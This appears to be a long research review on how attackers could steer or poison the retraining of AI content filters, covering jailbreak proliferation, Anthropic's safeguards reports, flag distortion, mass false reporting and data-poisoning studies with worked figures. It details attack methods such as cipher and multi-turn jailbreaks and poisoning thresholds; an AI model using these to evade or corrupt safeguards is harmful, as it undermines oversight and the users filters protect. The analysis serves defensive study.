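A human reviewer is probably the closest counterpart to a guard in AI filtering. An operator can't have people read all its traffic, so it has to divide reviewers' time among categories of harm, such as fraud and cyberattacks. If it assigns reviewers to the categories where it has recently caught attackers, someone mainly interested in fraud could send some obvious cyberattack requests to draw reviewers away from fraud.

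The maximin split gives the operator a fallback that doesn't depend on what attackers appear to want. If there were enough reviewers to cover one of two equally busy categories, and a missed attack in the first did three times as much harm as one in the second, the operator would review 75% of the first and 25% of the second. Attempted attacks, including those caught, would then do the same harm on average in either category, and no pattern of past attacks could mislead the operator into doing worse. But the split also ignores past attacks when they show what attackers really want, and using that evidence would have halved the operator's losses in the two-target game.

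The comparison works less well for the filter itself. A stricter filter also blocks harmless requests, whereas guards in a security game affect only attackers. Automated checks are also much less scarce than guards, because an operator who has trained a classifier can usually run it on every category at once.

The model also leaves out some features of attacks on an AI service. Attackers can send requests in several categories at once, and they usually can't see how the operator divides its reviewers. A more serious problem for the proposed remedy is Gan and colleagues' assumption that a liar keeps imitating the same false type after the defender has settled on a schedule, because a sudden change would reveal the lie. Someone who can open a new account may be able to mislead the operator with one account and attack with another.

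A reviewer who finds a harmful request can add it to the filter's training data, whereas a guard in these games who stops an attack on A doesn't make A any safer the next day. Drawing reviewers away from a category therefore lets some attacks through unseen and also deprives the next version of the filter of examples from that category.

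## How AI content filters are retrained in practice

A shortage of real examples matters less now that language models can write many of the examples that filters learn from, sometimes starting from a single real attack. An attacker's influence over the next version of a filter therefore depends on how the operator combines traffic, reports and written rules into training data.

### One attack, a thousand examples

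In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that operators watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a filter that nobody can beat. They proposed this because no defence at the time could withstand determined attackers, who had publicly broken even leading ones within hours of release.

Peng and colleagues' method relies on *jailbreak proliferation*. The operator shows a language model one observed jailbreak, and the model summarizes how it works, then writes versions of it for other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 versions for each kind of jailbreak and retrained the filter on these and harmless queries.

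The researchers tested the idea on six known jailbreak strategies, such as hiding a request in a code or leading the model towards a forbidden topic over a long conversation. They ran each strategy on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The defence could learn from successful attacks in one set. A second set tested it on the same strategy, and a third on a variant it had never seen. For example, a filter that had learned from requests in simple ciphers then faced requests in Morse code. They also counted how often the defended system refused ordinary queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

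Of five defences, fine-tuning the filter worked best. With one example of each strategy, it reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on unseen variants. Text-matching patterns written by a language model also stopped most familiar attacks but did much worse on variants. Generating more examples per jailbreak greatly improved the fine-tuned filter.

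Peng and colleagues adjusted the retrained filter's blocking threshold to keep its refusal rate the same as before. Refusals on WildChat then rose only slightly, which suggests that the filter had become better at recognizing jailbreaks, not just stricter. However, the filter's harmless training examples also came from WildChat, which the researchers acknowledge probably explains part of the result.

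The experiment assumes that a slower check can recognize successful jailbreaks after the model has answered. The researchers also chose the unseen variants themselves, whereas a real attacker would look for variants the new filter misses. The 93.6% figure therefore measures how well the filter generalizes, but not how well it would resist such an attacker.

### Testing on later attacks

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of the same method on about 16,000 prompts written by people who had tried to break an early version of its filters. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half, trained a filter on the variants and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

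Splitting the prompts by date makes the test more realistic, because the later prompts reflect anything the attackers had learned in the meantime. But the attackers wrote those prompts before the retrained filter existed, so they weren't trying to beat it. Anthropic expects that some future attacks will get around this kind of defence entirely and require a different one.

Retraining also raised the filter's false positive rate on a set of harmless graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought the likely cause was increased blocking of general biology content, and that generating more harmless examples of advanced biology could probably fix it. The set is much harder than ordinary traffic for a filter meant to stop biological weapons, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a typical user would be refused.

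Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Releasing it could take days longer. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of finding a problem, but an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require weeks or months. Training and evaluation together take less than three hours, about 1% of a ten-day response, so faster training would do little to shorten how long a known jailbreak keeps working.

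The response also can't start until someone finds the jailbreak. Anthropic looks for jailbreaks with classifiers that are too slow to run during a conversation, and it pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets. A bug bounty offers $1,500 to $26,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic then decides how to respond based on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what a fix would require and how it would affect legitimate users.

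With all these measures in place, Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This forecast did not cover jailbreaks that their discoverers kept private. Anthropic thought someone planning a biological attack was unlikely to find one of those well before everyone else who was looking.

Anthropic generates much of its filter's training data from a written *constitution* rather than from attacks. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the constitution sorts uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, clearly acceptable, and possibly acceptable but related to the danger in question. Anthropic uses it to generate example prompts and answers for each group, then trains the filter on them. An attacker can't influence this data by sending traffic unless Anthropic changes the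 constitution in response.

### A filter that labels its own traffic

Piet and colleagues relied much more on traffic, retraining their detector every week on labels it had generated itself. This cut missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% and worked about as well as having people label all the past data every week.

The way the researchers built the dataset may have helped the detector. Some of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted on which ones worked. For each day, the researchers drew jailbreaks at random, giving popular ones a higher chance of selection, so a popular jailbreak could appear repeatedly over several weeks and the detector had a good chance to learn it. The dataset also left out attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks written for a single harmful request.

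Self-labelling fails on completely new kinds of jailbreak because a detector that misclassifies one as harmless then trains on its own wrong label. Piet and colleagues built a second system, *active monitoring*, to catch these attacks. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the request that came with it, combines the jailbreak with several questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model answers them.

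Active monitoring doesn't depend on what past jailbreaks looked like, and it found some computer-generated attacks that the self-labelling detector missed. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the self-labelling detector. The researchers therefore suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain a filter automatically.

Of the pipelines described here, the self-labelling detector most resembles the learner in the theory. It retrains on a fixed schedule, adds to its past data and needs nobody's approval. But the tests did not include attackers who adapted to it, so the results can't show whether attackers can steer it.

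### The filters of Claude Fable 5

A more recent example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 as its most capable generally available model. Its filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a filter triggers, a less capable model (at first Claude Opus 4.8) usually answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*.

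According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company trained the cybersecurity filter on harmful exchanges that it had collected and altered to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about. It repeatedly added new attacks produced by automated systems, and it gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because those could enable large-scale abuse. The *System Card* does not specify whether the original exchanges came from users.

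Anthropic also deliberately set the filters to catch requests that were probably harmless. This *safety margin* was larger than in any of its earlier launches. Several changes followed over the next three months.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the filters | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with a wide safety margin | Fallbacks in under 5% of all sessions, but on almost all biology questions |
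| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | More fallbacks during routine coding and debugging |
| 7 August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with an even wider cybersecurity margin | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, by Anthropic's definition |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, before the July change, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

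Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. So one report of what Anthropic considered a minor bypass led to a stricter filter, which made things worse for people doing ordinary programming. Because the government was involved, this case is a poor guide to how Anthropic handles a typical report.

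The biology filter changed in the other direction and for different reasons. Anthropic had launched it with a very broad scope so that people in other fields could start using the model while work on the filter continued. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic then rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Before release, it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research with both harmful and beneficial uses.

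Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a wider cybersecurity margin and fewer false positives for Fable 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the company's figure of a 60% reduction. A more accurate classifier could achieve both. But the system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so the figure may leave out harmless requests that the wider margin is meant to catch.

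### How far companies use flags for training

A flag can prompt someone to investigate and perhaps rewrite the filter's rules, or it can become a label on a training example. An attacker who submits flags has much more precise control when the flags become labels. Anthropic's statements show that flags can prompt investigations, but not how often flags are used as labels.

In 2025, Anthropic said it would gather user feedback on false positives and keep refining its classifiers. It also said that its slower monitoring systems sometimes help improve the filters by identifying jailbreaks. In 2026, it described the intended scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, wrote that they might change "in response to feedback", and invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks for review. Anthropic did not say in any of these statements whether a complaint about a refusal enters the training data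 directly.

Anthropic's data storage rules leave open whether it trains its filters on customer traffic. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. It said the data would help it defend against new attacks and reduce false positives, and that it would not use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. Training a filter is presumably a safety purpose, so this promise doesn't seem to rule it out.

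Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that employees can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, and a log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Under a separate rule, Anthropic keeps consumers' feedback on Claude's answers for five years. This would allow the company to train on the feedback, but it isn't evidence that it does.

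In September 2026, The Stack reported that business customers of Fable 5.1 would be able to store their retained traffic in their own cloud systems, where Anthropic's software could still monitor it for misuse. It also reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. These policies concern where the data is stored and give little information about how either company retrains its filters. OpenAI, Google and other companies may handle updates and user reports differently from Anthropic.

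### Slow updates and missed attacks help the attacker

The learner in the theory can change its action after every round, but a deployed filter stays the same until the next release. This delay helps a patient attacker. In the three-response game, an attacker who stayed quiet for 540 rounds and then attacked for 360 earned 210 points against a filter that updated after every round. If the operator updates the filter only once every 90 rounds, it allows the first 90 attacks, instead of 60, and restricts the other 270. The attacker then earns 225 points, 25% more than the Stackelberg value of 180.

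The guarantees that come with low regret are already weak for weekly releases and may disappear altogether when updates are less frequent. Anthropic announced two changes to Fable's cybersecurity filter in the 12 weeks after launch, a rate of about nine a year. With ten candidate filters and nine rounds, Hartline's bound on the regret of the Hedge rule is slightly more than the whole range of possible payoffs, so it guarantees nothing. Anthropic may also make smaller, unannounced changes, in which case the real number of rounds is higher.

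A longer gap between releases gives attackers more time to use a jailbreak. Trajectory Labs, a company that tested Fable 5's filters before launch, needed five days to adapt a jailbreak from an earlier version to the one Anthropic released. If a similar attacker faced a new version every week, they would have two days left to use the jailbreak. The 62-day gap between the July and September changes would leave them 57 days, provided that Anthropic didn't find the jailbreak and fix the filter sooner.

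Operators also miss some attacks. A successful attack that no monitor, researcher or user notices benefits the attacker and gives operators no reason to change the filter. Avoiding detection is therefore probably more useful to an attacker than planning around the update rule.

The fallback notice immediately shows users, including attackers, how the filter judged a request, and Anthropic's announcements sometimes show whether an update made the filter looser or stricter. Hiding this information would make it harder for legitimate users to understand why they got a weaker answer.

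Someone who wants the filter to block more harmless requests could report minor bypasses and hope that each fix makes the filter stricter, as the July fix did. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale that might limit this. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer gets the lowest rating, regardless of other factors. The company plans to use these ratings to decide how to respond, but the scale is still a draft.

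### Generated examples and release tests hinder the attacker

Attackers can steer a filter that follows past averages because a long quiet period outweighs the attacks that come after it. Generating training examples from detected attacks can reverse this. In the first toy game, each quiet round adds 0.25 points to the loose filter's lead over the strict one, and each attack subtracts 0.75. If the operator turns every detected attack into 1,000 training examples, and each example counts as much as a quiet round, a single detected attack subtracts 750 points, enough to cancel 3,000 quiet rounds.

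The same is true of the patient attacker in the three-response game. If the operator updates every 90 rounds and counts each attack 1,000 times, the first 90 attacks still succeed, but the filter blocks everything after the next update. The attacker earns 90 points, half the Stackelberg value of the original game.

Such a heavy weight on attacks would also make the filter block far too much. In the first toy game, the operator would choose the strict filter once about one round in 3,000 contained an attack, when they should do so only once one in four does. An operator has to correct for this by adding harmless examples or adjusting the threshold, as Peng and colleagues did. The corrected filter may be better at recognizing one family of attacks without being stricter overall. The toy games don't allow this correction, because their operator can only choose between finished filters.

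This kind of improvement reduces the number of attacks that even the simplest attacker can get past the filter. In the allow-or-block game, that number depended on how many harmless requests looked the same to the filter as the attack. If retraining teaches the filter to distinguish a jailbreak from those requests, the attacker has to find a new disguise. Each detection then sets the attacker back more than it does in the theory, since it can expose a whole family of similar attacks.

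Written rules also make the filter less dependent on past data. When Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution, it could generate as many new examples as it needed and change the filter's behaviour in one release, without waiting for months of harmless biology questions to outweigh the earlier data. An operator could reverse a gradual shift caused by an attacker in the same way, as long as it noticed the shift.

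Deleting data could also make staying quiet less useful to attackers. If an operator trains on stored traffic and deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days but keeps flagged ones for longer, a long quiet period soon disappears from its records while evidence of attacks remains. Whether this applies to Anthropic's filters depends on how much stored traffic is used to train them, which isn't stated in the company's retention policy.

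If a person checks examples before they enter the training data, an attacker has to mislead the reviewer as well as the filter. But reviewers can make mistakes, and generating variants of a mislabelled example could copy the wrong label to many others. An attacker might exploit this through *data poisoning*, which means changing a model's behaviour by influencing its training examples.

Testing new versions before release can also catch gradual steering by showing that a filter has become too loose. Before releasing its 2025 filters, Anthropic tested them on successful attacks that outside testers had found against an early version. The new filters blocked 98.3% of these attacks, while an older system that had held up well against human testers blocked 93.1%. If an operator refuses to release any version that scores worse than the last one on such a test, traffic alone can't lower the released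 filter's score.

A test of this kind protects only against attacks that resemble those in the test set. For Fable 5, Anthropic added an automated attacker that can converse with the model for up to 400 turns, and can go back or start again when the filter blocks it. The attacker completed 5% of a set of simple hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual filters. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute still needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. Attackers can therefore find gaps that remain after extensive testing, which is different from creating new ones through the filter's training data.

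An outsider trying to work out whether an attacker could steer a filter through retraining would need details of the training procedure that developers usually keep private, above all the share of the training data that comes from real traffic. Anthropic has reasons not to publish all of them. It released its 2025 safeguards report only in redacted form, partly to withhold information that could help attackers.

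## Misleading a filter through the examples it learns from

In the games discussed so far, the learner finds out after every round what each of its actions would have earned. An operator depends largely on flags, which can be missing or wrong. Retraining on flags therefore reduces *recorded* losses, and guarantees such as low regret apply to those losses, which may differ greatly from the harm attackers do. An attacker who can distort the recorded losses may not need to plan around the update rule.

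### Three ways in which flags mislead

Many harmful items are never flagged. On an AI service, the person who receives a harmful answer often asked for it and so has no reason to report it. Even victims often don't report abuse. Only a few of the people interviewed for *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) had told the platform about the abuse they described. Some had found reporting frustrating in the past, and one survey respondent worried that reporting an account could get their own banned.

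Operators can also search for harmful items themselves. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. But that percentage covers only the ads that Meta found, so it doesn't show how many Meta missed.

Other flags are false. Some people flag harmless items out of malice, and others because they dislike them. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) cites research in which people were more likely to report statements, even accurate ones, as false if the statements contradicted their political views. A false flag can also mark a harmful item as harmless, as when a spammer reports spam as "not spam".

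Finally, nobody may discover that a blocked item was harmless. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, give up or go to another service without complaining. On social media, complaints have exposed many mistakes. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People presumably appeal more often when the platform was wrong, so the error rate across all decisions is probably lower. But many people never appeal, so the total number of errors must be higher than the number of justified reversals.

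### Low regret on the record, high regret in reality

The allow-or-block example shows how much missing flags can matter. The operator in that example loses 9 points for each attack let through and 1 point for each harmless request blocked, so it tolerates attacks as long as they make up no more than 10% of a category. Now suppose that only a fraction $q$ of successful attacks get a flag and that the rest drop out of the record. If attacks make up a share $p$ of requests, allowing everything has a recorded cost of $9qp$ per request, and blocking everything costs $1-p$. The record favours allowing, or is neutral, as long as

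$$p \le \frac{1}{1+9q}.$$

The limit is even higher if the operator treats every unflagged request as harmless, as an automated pipeline might. Each missed attack then also counts as a request that a strict filter would have blocked by mistake, and the limit becomes $1/(10q)$, capped at 100%.

| Share of successful attacks that get a flag | Tolerated share of attacks if missed attacks drop out of the record | Tolerated share if missed attacks count as harmless |
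|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% | 20% |
| 10% | 53% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 100% |

If 10% of successful attacks are flagged and the rest are missing from the record, an attacker can make 526 of 1,000 requests attacks. About 53 of them are flagged, for a recorded loss of about 474 points. Blocking everything would also have lost 474 points, one for each harmless request, so the filter has no regret on the record. Its actual loss is 4,734 points, so its real regret is 4,260.

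The two-action result still holds here, but for a game in which the operator loses 0.9 points for each missed attack instead of 9. The attacker still gains nothing extra from patience in that game, but doesn't need it, because even steady mixing now gets more than five times as many attacks through as it would with complete flags. By comparison, steering raised the attacker's earnings by only 17% in the three-response game.

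An operator who knew $q$ could restore the 10% limit by counting each flagged attack $1/q$ times. However, $q$ is hard to estimate because the operator has no record of unnoticed attacks. It also depends on the attacker, who can favour attacks that are unlikely to draw attention.

False labels have an equally simple effect. When a successful attack enters the record as harmless, allowing looks 9 points better and blocking looks 1 point worse. If this happens to $x$ attacks out of 1,000 requests, and the filter's recorded regret is at most $R$, the limit on successful attacks becomes

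$$a \le 100 + x + \frac{R}{10}.$$

Each false label that the operator accepts can therefore let one more attack through. False flags on harmless requests push the filter toward blocking more. In a category with 1,000 harmless requests and no attacks, just over 100 accepted false flags would make blocking everything look better than allowing everything.

Undiscovered mistakes can also keep a filter too strict. Suppose that a filter blocks every request in a category where 1% are attacks, and that 1% of the people it wrongly blocks complain. Suppose also that each wrongly blocked request does 1 point of harm and each allowed attack does 9. For every 1,000 requests, the filter does 990 points of harm, but complaints reveal only about 10. If reviewers recognize all ten attacks among the blocked requests, the record shows that allowing everything would have done 90 points of harm. The filter therefore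 keeps blocking, although allowing everything would have done 900 fewer points of harm.

The effects of missing both kinds of flag can cancel out. If the record includes only a fraction $r$ of the harm from wrongly blocking people, the tolerated share of attacks becomes $r/(r+9q)$. An operator who misses 90% of each kind of error still gets the correct limit of 10%. But attackers have a strong incentive to upset this balance, which ordinary users have little reason to restore.

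### How far a fixed share of the data can move a filter

An attacker can also mislead a filter without any false labels, by choosing what its training examples contain. How much the attacker can mislead it depends partly on how much of the data they supply. Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated this effect in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* for a simple detector of the kind used to protect computer networks. The detector represents each request as a point in space and tracks the average of past points (the *centroid*). It accepts any new point within a fixed distance (the *radius*) of the centroid, then updates the centroid.

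The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful point outside this area. They send points that lie as far toward the harmful one as the detector will still accept. Each accepted point moves the centroid slightly, until the area includes the harmful point.

If the attacker supplies all the new data, the number of attack points needed depends on how the detector weights old and new points. Suppose it starts with $n$ training points and the attacker sends $i$ more. If the detector keeps every point, its centroid moves by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii. If it gives each new point a fixed weight of $1/n$, the centroid moves by $i/n$ radii. With 1,000 initial points, moving the centroid by three radii takes at least 19,000 attack points if the detector keeps every point, but only 3,000 if the weight is fixed.

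A long memory therefore makes this attack harder, because each new point has less influence, but it helped the attacker in the three-response game. An operator choosing how quickly the filter should forget has to consider both effects.

Ordinary users' data limits the attack further. If the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the points, each of them pulls the centroid towards a spot one radius further on. The ordinary points pull it back towards its original position, and this pull gets stronger as the centroid moves away. If the centroid has moved by $D$ radii, the two forces balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$. The expected shift can therefore never exceed

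$$D_{\max} = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centroid by at most about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.25 radii with 20% of the data and a full radius with half of it. Prolonging the attack soon adds little. If each new point has a weight of 1/1,000 and the attacker supplies 5% of the data, the expected shift reaches 61% of its limit after 1,000 points of traffic and 94% after 3,000.

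Kloft and Laskov applied this formula to real web traffic and 20 types of attack on web servers. Depending on the type, an attacker would have needed to supply 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic for the detector to accept the attack. The formula was accurate in a simulation of one of the hardest cases, where the calculated minimum was 15.2%. The attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

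These shares are fairly low because the harmful requests already looked similar to ordinary ones, lying only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted area. A well-disguised jailbreak may be about as close to what a content filter allows.

The formula assumes that ordinary traffic doesn't change and that the detector keeps learning from all of it. In practice, a detector that has moved starts to reject some ordinary traffic, which increases the attacker's share of the data it learns from. Kloft and Laskov show that the limit changes little if the operator stops updating and returns to a safe version whenever the false positive rate exceeds a low cap. With a cap of 0.5% and an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, the limit rises from 0.053 to about 0.058 radii.

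A modern content filter is much more complicated than a centroid, so these numbers don't apply to one. The attacker's share may also be hard to define. Someone who sends one in every thousand requests to an AI service has almost no influence on the overall average, but they could supply half of the requests on a rare topic. If the filter treats that topic separately, the relevant share is the attacker's share of requests on that topic.

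This attack relies on many successive updates but doesn't require the attacker to plan ahead. Pushing as far as possible at each step is also the best long-term strategy against a detector that keeps all past data points or gives new ones a fixed weight.

### When it helps to anticipate later updates

Timing matters more against classifiers that make a small correction after every example, which Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*. Their attacker knows the training procedure and the complete sequence of examples, including future ones, and can alter a limited number of them.

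In the *semi-online* setting, the attacker cares only about how the final classifier performs, like someone weakening a filter before one large attack. In the *fully online* setting, the attacker wants every version of the classifier to perform badly, like someone who sends harmful requests all year.

Wang and Chaudhuri ran tests on four datasets, including one of spam emails. Attackers who took the order of the examples into account did more damage than those who ignored it or only reversed labels. Attackers generally did damage more easily in the semi-online setting, where the final classifier could depend heavily on a few examples.

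Classifiers whose learning rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable, because their early examples had a lasting influence that later ones could do little to correct. This drawback of slow adaptation doesn't appear with the centroid detector, because Kloft and Laskov's attacker arrives only after the detector has learned from clean data.

In these attacks, the attacker plans for a whole series of updates using knowledge of future data that no real attacker has. The attacker in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) knows the update rule, the current model and all the data so far, but has to estimate what will arrive next.

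The attacker can alter each example before the learner sees it. Every round adds a penalty that grows with the size of the alteration and with the model's distance from the one the attacker wants. Keeping the total penalty low is a control problem, like finding the path through the learner's totals in Deng and colleagues' analysis of steering. The attacker plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again with the latest data.

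In one experiment, the learner estimates the centres of two groups of numbers, which are really at −1 and +1. It starts with estimates of −2 and +2, and the attacker wants to move them to −3 and +3. The table gives the attacker's total cost over 500 rounds, with later costs counting for less.

| Attacker's approach | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No alterations | 3,643 |
| Minimize the cost of the current round | 3,372 |
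| Plan 100 rounds ahead with estimated data | 1,265 |
| Plan with full knowledge of future data | 1,256 |

An attacker who considered only the current round achieved about 11% of the possible saving, while one who planned ahead achieved over 99%. The short-sighted attacker made small alterations that never moved the estimates far. The planner made large alterations early on and then needed only small ones to keep the estimates in place. Steering involves a similar early sacrifice.

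Zhang and colleagues found similar results in ten tests on real datasets. The short-sighted attacker did little better than no attack at all. The planner matched an attacker who knew the full future in all seven tests where it could look 80 rounds ahead. It did worse in the other three, where limited computing time restricted it to 20 rounds.

This is good evidence that anticipating successive updates can make poisoning much more effective. However, the attacker in these experiments is far more powerful than a user of an AI service, who can only add their own examples. The attacker sees the model after every update and can alter any example, including other people's.

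### What happened to spam filters

Poisoning can also work without such planning. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested attacks on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate email. The paper assumed that an organization retrains the filter regularly, for example weekly, on all the email its members receive.

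The attacker in the tests could write emails but had no control over their labels. The filter was trained on the attack emails correctly labeled as spam. These emails contained huge numbers of ordinary words, so the retrained filter treated those words as signs of spam and stopped recognizing legitimate messages. With 101 attack emails in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, the filter became too inaccurate to be useful to most users.

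The attack emails were extremely long, so the 1% figure understates the size of the attack. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the original training set. A limit on each sender's share of messages would not have accounted for their length.

The result also shows why a small share of the data can damage one learner much more than another. Kloft and Laskov's detector ignores points outside its radius, so no single point can move it far, whereas a single email could change SpamBayes's scores for tens of thousands of words.

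Nelson and colleagues also tested a more selective attack, in which the attacker wants the filter to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in that message. In tests with 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words correctly was enough to change the filter's decision on 60% of the targeted messages.

In both attacks, the attacker poisons the training data once, before the filter retrains, and doesn't have to predict how the filter will change after that. Both are also meant to make the filter block legitimate email. These false positives can eventually help ordinary spammers, because people may turn the filter off.

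Spammers have tried to produce false negatives. Gmail learns from users who mark a message as spam or indicate that they want a sender's emails, according to Kumaran in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, so spammers can submit false labels. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report massive amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". Google detected at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

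Bursztein doesn't give figures for how much these reports changed the filter, so they show that attackers consider false flags worth the effort but are weaker evidence that the flags work. He describes several waves of attempts but doesn't indicate that the spammers planned each wave around the expected effects of the last.

### Coordinated false reports and poisoned feedback

People also use false reports to get legitimate content removed. *The weaponization of platform governance* (Meisner, 2023) studied "mass reporting", in which attackers automatically flag a social media creator's posts to trigger removals and bans. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) interviewed people who flag content. One participant described friends and colleagues who lost access to their accounts after hateful users reported them for spam or other invented offences.

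Such claims can be hard to confirm. TikTok creators in Ethiopia have blamed mass reporting for sudden suspensions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia media report alleges that the weaponization of content moderation is silencing*. TikTok replied that the allegations rested on a few anecdotal opinions and that it reviews the content of reported videos. Creators see only the suspension and normally can't tell whether false reports, an automated decision or a real violation caused it.

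False reports can also be legal claims. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes continued misuse of the US copyright takedown system and notes that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit such systems. Language models make it easier to write many plausible complaints, each worded differently. This could mislead any operator that treats a large number of similar complaints as evidence that they are true.

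Most of this evidence concerns the immediate effect of a report, such as a removed post or a suspended account. It doesn't show that false reports changed how a classifier treated later posts. For that to happen, the platform would also have to use the reports, or the decisions based on them, as training labels.

Thousands of people can report the same public post on social media, but a conversation with a chatbot is usually private, so an attacker can flag only their own. They can't directly get someone else's request blocked. But they write both the example and the flag, which gives them more control over what the filter might learn if the operator accepts the flag.

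User feedback can have large effects when it goes straight into training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied language models trained on users' upvotes and downvotes, and found that one user without special access could change a model's behaviour for everyone, using only prompts and votes. The attack could add false facts to the model's knowledge, make it more likely to write insecure code, or get it to produce fake financial news.

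This experiment involved the model that answers users rather than a filter, and the effect depends on the operator training on votes without catching the malicious ones. But it shows that votes can change more than a model's style. The user also doesn't need to anticipate a series of updates, since they only have to reward the answers they want the model to learn.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on filters. It found that poisoning about 1% of the training data used for rapid response could cause high rates of false positives or false negatives after one round of retraining.

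Attackers may therefore have little reason to work out a long plan if a simpler method is enough. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue from real-world evidence that attackers tend to use simple tactics, even though researchers have developed many powerful algorithms for attacking machine learning systems. Reporting masses of spam as "not spam" is a simple tactic. It requires many accounts and a guess that the filter learns from user reports, but no knowledge of the operator's payoffs or the exact update rule.

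## Update rules that are harder to steer

Most defences against steering and poisoning limit either how soon or how much one person's behaviour can change the filter. Each has a drawback for the operator, and some make a different attack easier.

### Acting late on what attackers teach

In the two-target security game, the attacker lost 0.5 points once by lying and gained 0.75 points in every later round. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose delaying the gain so long that it no longer outweighs the loss.

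In their model, the attacker values later rounds less than earlier ones. A point in the next round is worth γ points now, a point in the round after that is worth γ² points, and so on, where γ is a number below 1 called the *discount factor*. A factor of 0.9 would suit an attacker who has a 10% chance of being stopped after each round, for instance because the operator closes their account. If the attacker can earn at most 1 point per round, their total earnings are worth at most 1/(1 − γ) points now, which is 10 points when γ is 0.9.

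Suppose the learner waits $D$ rounds before it uses anything it observes. What the attacker does today then affects only rounds that are at least $D$ rounds away, and those are worth at most

$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of 30 rounds, the attacker will never give up more than about 0.42 points in a round to mislead the learner. In the two-target game, a delay of 26 rounds would be enough to make the lie unprofitable.

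Small lies can still benefit the attacker, so the learner has to allow for them. Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm for security games keeps a range for how much protection each target needs. When the attacker picks a target, the algorithm raises the lower end of that target's range to just below the protection the target had in that round, in case the choice was a lie. The number of tests the algorithm needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, rather than with the cube of that number, as in the best earlier method.

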